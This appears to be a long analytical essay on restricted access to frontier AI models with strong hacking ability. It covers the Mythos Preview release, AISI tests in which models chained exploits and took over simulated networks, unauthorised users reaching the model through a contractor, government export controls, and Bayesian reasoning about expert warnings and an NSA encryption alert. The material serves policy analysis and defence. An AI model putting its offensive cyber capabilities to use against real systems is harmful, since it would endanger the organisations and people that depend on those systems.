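AISI found such a problem in its own systems. Its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to search a test copy of AISI's research platform. One model combined five steps to reach other users' work and data, exploiting a mistake in how AISI had set up its cloud service. The cloud provider could not have fixed the mistake by updating its own software, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

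The same exercise also makes exclusion look less harmful to defenders. Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing, and AISI thought any recent model would probably help a defender. A company without Mythos Preview could therefore do much useful work with models already on sale, though it might miss the most complicated attacks.

Anthropic widened access on 2 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the expansion brought the total to about 200 participants, with the new ones coming from 15 countries and from industries including power, healthcare and communications. This answered part of the criticism, but it came eight weeks into the head start, so the new participants had less time to act on what they found.

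### Unauthorised users

Adding participants also makes a restriction harder to enforce. A few members of a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they got access partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) noted that they kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that the incident affected Anthropic's own systems.

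Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that this group of curious strangers had the model before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency. The restriction had kept out an important defender without stopping the group.

If each organisation with access had a 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak in a month would be about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. Anthropic could reduce the danger by choosing careful partners and watching how they use the model, but giving access to many more defenders would still create more places where a leak could occur.

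A leak like this is much less serious than theft of the model. Anthropic still runs the model, so it can examine the requests and close the account, whereas someone who steals the parameters can run a copy for as long as they like. An imperfect restriction can still reduce harm, since a handful of unauthorised users is far fewer than everyone on the internet. Restricting access offers the least protection against foreign intelligence agencies, which are better than a chat group at finding a careless contractor and more likely to hide what they are doing.

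### Kimi K3 and the length of the head start

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, exactly 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

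| Test | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so three times in April, but this is weak evidence of a difference in ability, because a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The other results are more informative. Kimi K3 was catching up at attacking a weakly defended network, but it couldn't complete any exploits of the kind that had worried Anthropic most.

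The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for these preliminary tests, so the comparison measures ability, not what an ordinary customer could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's parameters under a custom licence, so other people can now run it on their own machines.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. Once open models catch up, nobody can take the ability back. Restricting closed models gives defenders only as much time as the lag lasts, so critics can use a short lag to argue that the restriction achieves little. Still, 100 days is long enough to write and install many patches if people work quickly, though not for the water company in the earlier example, even with monthly patching.

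The lag also limits how long a restriction makes sense. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, blocking that work on a closed model mostly hinders people who obey the rules. In June, Anthropic proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond widely available tools. By that standard, developers should relax some filters as open models improve, and keep the strictest ones for abilities that open models still lack.

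### Security as a contest of spending

The writer Drew Breunig gave another reason a temporary restriction could matter. AISI had found that Mythos Preview got further through a simulated attack when it could use more tokens. Breunig concluded that if extra spending keeps producing exploits, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. Willison (2026) quoted the argument in April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The title refers to a security method used by some cryptocurrencies, in which an attacker would have to outspend everyone else on computing.

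If Breunig is right, a head start helps because defenders can spend before attackers begin, and Anthropic's $100 million in free usage would pay for some of that. Willison thought open-source software would become more valuable, since its users can share the cost of securing it. A $20,000 search for flaws in a library used by 10,000 companies costs $2 per company. But attackers also benefit when many companies use the same library, because they may be able to use one flaw against all 10,000.

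The argument works best for a popular program with skilled maintainers and few easy flaws left, and it fails in several other cases. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and Project Glasswing already had more findings than people could check and repair. Another $100 million in tokens would have added to this backlog unless someone also paid for engineers.

AISI's cloud exercise shows how little an AI search for attacks can cost in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 worth, and the search that found the five-step attack cost under £150. Asking a model to read the source code took little effort to start, but it needed more staff time than any other method because experienced engineers had to work out which of its many alarming reports were serious. Skilled people were scarcer than money, although AISI thought a larger budget might have found more.

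Defenders also don't have to find every flaw an attacker could pay to find. They can require a second proof of identity at login, divide the network into separate parts, and watch for intruders. In AISI's exercise, a basic alarm system missed everything the agents did, while a more advanced one detected some of their aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials. The better alarm could help defenders stop an attack even if they didn't know which flaw it used.

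Finally, many attackers aren't trying to outspend anyone. The person who attacked online shops with Cairn moved on when the agents failed. A shop can escape that kind of attacker by fixing ordinary weaknesses, however much a foreign government might spend on a more important target.

### What the US government did

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the withdrawal to worries that the order could make American AI companies less competitive.

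Trump signed a weaker version of the order on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release, while the May draft had asked for 90, according to Tom's Hardware. The National Security Agency, CISA and the federal standards agency would build a classified test to decide which models qualify. Participation is voluntary and no developer needs a licence, though Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that this may become normal in the industry. The order also tells agencies to prioritise defending the government's own systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

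Ten days later, the Commerce Department took a much harder line. A letter to Anthropic from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that existing law clearly allows this. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

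The letter was aimed at keeping a model from Chinese spies and relied partly on rules about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreign person everywhere. One Anthropic customer, whose staff in Canada lost access to the model, sued to overturn the order.

The order also interrupted defensive work, because the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Attackers had no general access to the unfiltered model, so the shutdown did little to hinder them and shortened the defenders' head start.

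Officials within the Commerce Department were inconsistent. The department's CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order prompted by a bypass of the earlier version, though Lutnick may have had information that Anthropic didn't. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The company wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear, public rules.

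OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but called this a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Within a month, officials had chosen a voluntary review, imposed a compulsory licence on one company, made a request to another, and withdrawn the licence.

Foreign governments learned that they could lose a defensive tool without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve, and continue investing in basic security. The first two suggestions work against the American policy. An ally that fears losing Mythos 5 has a reason to rely on a model like Kimi K3, which the US government can't switch off.

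### What the June release says about April

Anthropic put a comparable model on sale nine weeks after calling one too dangerous to release, which raised the question of whether the restriction had been necessary. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) emphasised that the public was getting a model of the same class. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) emphasised what Anthropic had blocked. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more here because Anthropic released the model's other abilities while still restricting its hacking ability to selected organisations.

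The calm after Fable 5's release is therefore little evidence that an unfiltered release in April would have been safe. It is better evidence that the filters worked, though attackers had cheaper models to use and may not have tried very hard to bypass the filters.

Anthropic also didn't wait for defenders to finish patching. Less than three weeks before the release, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws reported to them. Releasing the public version then was consistent with the case for a head start only because Anthropic believed the filters would keep attackers from using the full hacking ability.

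This strengthens Barak's criticism of the April decision. The head start came from giving defenders an unfiltered model early, which Anthropic could have done while also selling a filtered one. Withholding the filtered model helped defenders only to the extent that its safeguards were not yet good enough. Anthropic said they were inadequate, and its later investment in them makes this plausible, but it has published no test of the April safeguards that would let others judge.

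## Judging and deciding when evidence is thin

Most people who heard Anthropic's warning in April could not test the model themselves, and many had to act long before anyone settled the argument. The head of security at a bank, for example, had to decide whether to believe Anthropic, the practitioners who urged calm, or AISI, and also what to do that week. These were separate decisions, because it can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen.

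### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose sensibly between experts who disagree. Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, sets aside the obvious answer, which is to become an expert, because most people lack the time or the ability. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use instead:

1. The arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other's objections.
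2. Agreement from other experts.
3. The opinions of people who can judge expertise, including those who award qualifications.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Suppose a company's head of security wants to know how much easier AI has made it to break into companies like hers. She compares the views of Anthropic, AISI, and Anthony Grieco of Cisco, who thought in May that people would need a lot of skill to get the most from Mythos Preview.

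She can't tell whether most of the technical claims are true, but she can notice who answers objections. Goldman thinks that an expert who keeps rebutting a rival, and whose own evidence goes unrebutted, probably knows more, though he warns that a quick, smooth reply may only reflect practice. Anthropic has only partly answered Heidy Khlaaf's objections. It eventually published the figures on false positives she had demanded, but not the comparison with existing tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges the main objection to the institute's early tests, that they had no defenders. Grieco's comparison with a Formula One car doesn't address the researcher's finding that Mythos Preview needed less careful prompting than its predecessors.

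Qualifications help only if they are relevant to the question. Grieco's job is good evidence that he knows how companies defend their networks, but weaker evidence that he can predict how quickly models will improve. The reverse is true of Anthropic's researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both let AISI test their models. This is an unusual endorsement of AISI, though the companies may also want to stay on good terms with the British government.

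Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies might have funded the more promising drugs or read doubtful results generously, so the gap doesn't imply that anyone lied. Anthropic has an obvious interest in Mythos Preview. Cisco sells security products, so Grieco had little commercial reason to play down the threat. AISI's budget depends on ministers taking AI risks seriously. Goldman thinks a bias is hardest for a novice to notice when a whole field shares it, and everyone who tests models for hacking ability has some interest in the subject seeming important.

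Experts' track records may be the best evidence, though it isn't obvious how a novice could tell whether an expert was right. Goldman answers that some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Claims about AI hacking have become checkable much sooner.

| Who | Estimate or forecast | What happened |
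|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Time horizons were doubling every eight months | AISI cut this to 4.7 months in February, and new models then beat that trend too |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up | OpenAI took a little over three |
| AISI, before the December test | No model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy | Two did |

Each time, AISI and Anthropic underestimated how quickly the models would improve. According to Engadget, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Anyone who suspects AISI of exaggerating to protect its budget has to explain why it kept guessing too low. These errors are a reason to distrust AISI's next forecast, but not its account of what a model did in a test, because reporting a result takes a different skill from forecasting. Grieco's view also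 looks worse now that an attacker with little skill has broken into government systems. Still, all three have only a short record.

The head of security should therefore rely mostly on AISI for what the models have done in tests, and on people like Grieco for how a real company differs from a simulated one. Goldman's method can't help her much beyond that, because she needs some expertise just to tell whether someone has answered an objection or changed the subject.

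### Counting agreement

By December a long list of officials had warned about AI hacking, and it is tempting to count them. Goldman shows when this is a mistake. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The strength of their combined testimony is a likelihood ratio, which is the product of two parts:

(chance that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ chance that X believes it if it is false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

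If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y agrees with X 100% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The second part is then 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, however reliable X is. The same is true if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Y's opinion has extra value only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose the head of security thinks there is a 50% chance that a claim about a new model is true. AISI then reports that it is true, which it would do 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The report is four times as likely if the claim is true, so her belief should rise to 80%. If a minister repeats AISI's finding in a speech, her belief should stay at 80%. If an agency checks AISI's work, and its checks always confirm correct findings and catch half of the mistaken ones, its agreement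 should raise her belief from 80% to 89%. If a laboratory instead gets the same result from its own test, which is as accurate as AISI's but has different weaknesses, her belief should rise from 80% to 94%.

When Andy Burnham read to MPs from AISI's letter, he was repeating AISI's claims without adding evidence of his own. The NCSC came closer to checking the evidence, because it had reviewed the design of Zero Energy. The sceptics' numbers should be judged in the same way, since a columnist who cites Aisle's experiment with small models adds no evidence beyond the experiment itself.

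Repeated runs of one test can mislead in the same way. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy are strong evidence that it can reliably beat that network. But all twelve runs had the same router error, so when judging whether the model could beat a different network, they should count as much closer to one success than to twelve.

### When missing evidence counts

Missing evidence counts against a claim only when the evidence would probably have appeared if the claim were true. When a hotel manager hears no alarm overnight, that is a good reason to think nobody broke in, but only if the alarm was on.

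People have made this mistake about the NSA, the American agency that breaks codes and protects the government's own. In 2000 the US standards institute adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help protect much of the internet's traffic. The NSA had supplied the seeds, the numbers used to generate the curves, and the institute never explained where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to give itself a secret way to break the encryption.

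An agency hiding a secret way in would almost certainly have kept quiet, but a secretive agency might easily have kept quiet about an innocent choice too. If the chance of silence was 99% with a secret way in and 80% without one, silence was only about 1.2 times as likely with one. It should therefore have raised the suspicion of a secret way in from 10% to about 12%.

In October an unreleased Claude model worked out where most of the seeds came from. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) explains that somebody made them with an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The ten start times the model recovered all fell between May 1997 and April 1998. Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had recalled in 2015 that he made the seeds from a joke phrase, but nobody ever found it. There was apparently no phrase to find, though the failure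 to find one could look sinister. The finding makes a backdoor much less likely but doesn't exclude it, because the model couldn't explain one of the seeds or how the NSA had chosen some other numbers that the curves need.

The same rule applies to whether AI models can take over well-defended networks. As of April, no outsider had tested this, so nobody would have seen a success even if the model had been capable of one. The lack of a demonstrated success was therefore no evidence against the claim.

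The table shows what different tests could add for someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a particular model can take over well-defended networks from the inside. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Kind of test | Chance of passing if the model has the ability | Chance of passing if it doesn't | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences, like The Last Ones | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
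| Hardened, but with Zero Energy's flaws | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Hardened, fully patched, with people responding | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

The likelihood ratios for a pass are about 1.6, 3 and 16. Passing an easy test is weak evidence that a model has the ability, but failing one is strong evidence that it doesn't, since a model that can't beat an undefended network is unlikely to beat a defended one. Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones was therefore weak evidence that it could beat a well-defended company's network. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is strong evidence that it lacked the ability.

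For the two Astra models, the important number is the 30%, the chance that a model unable to beat real defences would have solved Zero Energy anyway. Without the router error, the old patches and the disabled protections, that chance might have been 10%, and a pass would then have raised the belief to 69%. Someone who thinks the router error was the main reason the models succeeded might choose 60% instead, which would put the belief at only 27%. The disagreement about the December result is mostly about this number, and AISI can narrow the range when it repeats the test with the error corrected.

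Help Net Security points out that AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This gap is no more reassuring than the lack of a result on defended networks was in April.

### No catastrophe followed

Eight months after the announcement, AI hacking had caused no catastrophe. How much this counts against the alarm depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been if the alarm were justified.

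Suppose someone in April put the chance that models like Mythos Preview were extremely dangerous at 50%. If the models were that dangerous and anyone could use them, the chance of a catastrophe by December might be 40%. Eight months without a catastrophe would then lower the person's estimate to about 38%. But if restricting access cut the chance of a catastrophe to 5%, those months would probably have been calm whether or not the models were dangerous, and the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

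Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can say that the precautions worked, so that claim needs evidence too. If Project Glasswing prevented serious attacks, investigators should find that attackers tried to exploit flaws its partners had already fixed, and that they did more damage to machines without the fixes. Anthropic's published totals cover flaws and repairs but not attempts to exploit the flaws, so the lack of serious attacks is weak evidence for either side.

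The lack of a catastrophe will be better evidence against the alarm once anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, because restrictions on that model will no longer explain it. If another year or two then passes without a catastrophe, the people who raised the alarm should be much less sure that they were right.

### Deciding before the argument is settled

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Let p be the probability of a loss, L the size of the loss, C the cost of the precaution, and r the share of the loss that it would avert. Someone who does nothing expects to lose p × L on average. Someone who takes the precaution pays C and expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. The precaution is cheaper on average when C is less than p × r × L, or when:

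p > C / (rL)

Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a programme that would avert 10% of a $10 billion loss. The programme would save $1 billion if the loss occurred, so any probability of loss above 10% justifies the cost, even if the government thinks the loss is unlikely.

A bank might spend $1 million on overtime to bring its patches up to date and prevent 20% of a possible $500 million loss. Its threshold would be only 1%, which is why the bankers who met Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell in April could sensibly act on a warning that hadn't convinced them. Many of the precautions that Peter Haigh of the NCSC recommended in December also protect against human hackers. Infosecurity Magazine lists, among others, keeping tested backups and removing internet access from services that don't need it. For these precautions, p is the chance of a serious attack of any kind, so a company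 can be above the threshold even if it ignores AI.

Restricting a model is harder to justify. The cost includes losses from flaws that excluded defenders fail to find, and r, the share of the possible loss that the restriction averts, may be small if attackers will soon have a comparable model. Suppose a restriction costs $500 million and the possible loss is $10 billion. If the restriction averts 20% of the loss, the threshold probability is 25%. If it averts only 2%, the threshold is 250%, so no probability could justify it. People can therefore agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to withhold it, as in the April argument over safeguards.

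The formula also helps show when more evidence is worth waiting for. Someone who thinks the probability is between 5% and 40% can immediately take a precaution with a threshold of 1% and reject one with a threshold of 60%. A better test would help only with precautions whose thresholds fall between 5% and 40%.

The rule treats a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it, but an AI developer may pay for a restriction that mainly protects hospital patients, who have no say in the decision. The rule also assumes that whoever decides could survive the loss. A small company that would go bankrupt has reason to spend more on precautions than the rule allows, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

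### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work. He reasoned that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. A 99% probability would be plenty for a claim about a new paint, but far too low for the claim about the bomb.

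On this view, an AISI scientist needs more evidence to tell hospitals that a model can't get past their defences than to tell them that it might. A false reassurance could lead to cancelled operations, while a false warning might lead to some unnecessary maintenance.

Other philosophers object that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people weigh the consequences. NCSC analysts do roughly this when they use their fixed scale of probabilities. Rudner anticipated the objection and replied that scientists who report a probability still accept the claim that the evidence supports that number. He was right that someone still has to judge when the evidence is enough. Before it began the test, AISI had to decide how many checks of Zero Energy were enough, and its checks missed the router error.

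Even so, the objection is good practical advice, because it keeps people from counting the stakes twice. Suppose an agency issues a warning at a probability of 10% because it knows a mistake would be terrible. A minister who hears only the word "dangerous" may treat the danger as certain and then weigh the consequences again. In the example of the $10 billion loss, a 10% probability justifies spending up to $100 million but certainty would justify $1 billion, so the minister could spend ten times too much even though nobody lied.

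Acting on small probabilities also produces many false alarms. If the government in that example issues ten separate warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right, it should expect nine to be false alarms. It breaks even, spending $1 billion in total and saving about $1 billion the one time the danger is real. But after nine false alarms, the public may stop listening. If only half as many people respond to the next warning, the programme averts 5% of the loss instead of 10%, and the threshold for acting rises from 10% to 20%. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 may have made people less willing to listen to Anthropic's warning in April. An agency can limit the damage by stating a probability and saying what would show the warning to be wrong.

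### The encryption warning

All of these problems arose on 2 December, when the NSA told the operators of American national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. It said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, and called this, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". It did not describe the discoveries or name the companies. On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

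Encryption of this kind depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Two computers use them to agree on a secret key over a public network, and a website uses them to prove its identity with a digital certificate. Many systems rely on P-256, one of the elliptic curves whose seeds had caused suspicion. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, but nobody has built one. The American standards institute has already published replacements, called post-quantum encryption, that rely on different mathematics.

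Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published papers about the mathematics behind those replacements. One described an attack that would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Many people assumed the NSA was referring to this attack, but a US official said it was a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic then confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods.

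A novice therefore can't judge the arguments and has to rely on other evidence. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft supported the call for an upgrade, and the Australian Signals Directorate issued its own alert. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, included threats to cryptography among AI's "potentially catastrophic risks". In the same speech, covered in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, she said of her agency that "we're with the labs". Most of this agreement is probably based on the two companies' findings. The NSA's agreement is stronger evidence, because its cryptographers could have rejected a bad result. It also matters that two competitors found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether these were the same.

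There is less evidence about which systems are affected. Several cryptographers pointed to P-256, including Filippo Valsorda, who had offered the reward for explaining the seeds. But they were all inferring this from the same NSA document, and Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* stresses that Valsorda was interpreting indirect wording. NBC News's own source named P-256 and another curve, Curve25519. According to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, NBC also reported that the flaws did not affect RSA, the other main method in use. Yet Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

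If the NSA can already read traffic that uses a weak curve, it loses that access when people heed its warning to stop using the curve, which makes the warning more credible. But the NSA might prefer the replacements because it can break those. To address this worry, people can use hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would generally have to break both. A group of more than 20 cryptographers encourages hybrids in a statement that appears in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

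Nobody has published a working attack on P-256, but this is hardly evidence against the warning, because the AI companies or any government that had one would keep it secret. The cryptographers also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent. If a company reported that it had attacked RSA for months and failed, that would be a reason to trust RSA. Without such reports, the public can't yet tell whether a system resisted attack or nobody attacked it.

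The companies' actions after the warning are more informative than their statements. OpenAI and Anthropic moved up the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google announced that from 15 March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning before any site whose certificate uses P-256. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). A company is unlikely to inconvenience so many customers over something it considers trivial. But in the same article, the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi said that none of this indicated a practical way to break P-256 today.

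Mozilla acted without knowing what the companies had found. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, its engineers assume that governments with large resources may now be able to break at least one widely used system, which they call an "immediate but narrow threat". Firefox will therefore favour a stronger curve, P-384, when a website doesn't support post-quantum encryption, which about half of Firefox's connections already use.

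This was a reasonable decision because the precaution was cheap. Most organisations would have had to upgrade eventually, so C is only the extra cost of doing it sooner. If that is $2 million for a company that could avert 40% of a $100 million loss by upgrading early, the threshold is 5%. Because p is the chance that anyone breaks the old encryption by any method, including a quantum computer, a company that doubted the AI discoveries entirely could still have put p above the threshold. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda had already called for a faster upgrade after Google sharply reduced its estimate of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break curves like P-256.

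Much also depends on how long information has to stay secret. Spies can record encrypted messages today and read them when they find a way to break the encryption. A hotel guest's door code is worthless after checkout, but a copy of the guest's passport could be useful for years. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, thought the NSA's two statements seemed to conflict because the calmer one concerned the danger to most systems now, while the more urgent one concerned secrets that have to last. Rudner's argument supports this distinction, since a mistake about military secrets does more harm than one about door codes. Certificates are different, because someone who learns to forge one in 2030 can't use it to impersonate a website in 2026.

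People with little to protect needed to do almost nothing. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said most individuals and small businesses could leave the upgrade to their technology suppliers. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said the warning was strategic and not a tactical emergency.

The affair also did some of the harm of a false alarm. Rumours spread for about a week before Anthropic published its papers, and Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, complains that the rumours made it seem as if the sky was falling. She points out that a mathematical advance doesn't necessarily break a system in use. The mathematician Elliot Glazer accused Anthropic of causing "unnecessary panic" by keeping its papers secret for weeks. Their criticism was fair about the papers, but anyone who concluded that there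 was nothing else to worry about was proved wrong within days.

It would be more harmful if people kept their old encryption because they had heard that AI had weakened the replacements. The cryptographers warned against this because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than Anthropic's attack on the new ones would need.
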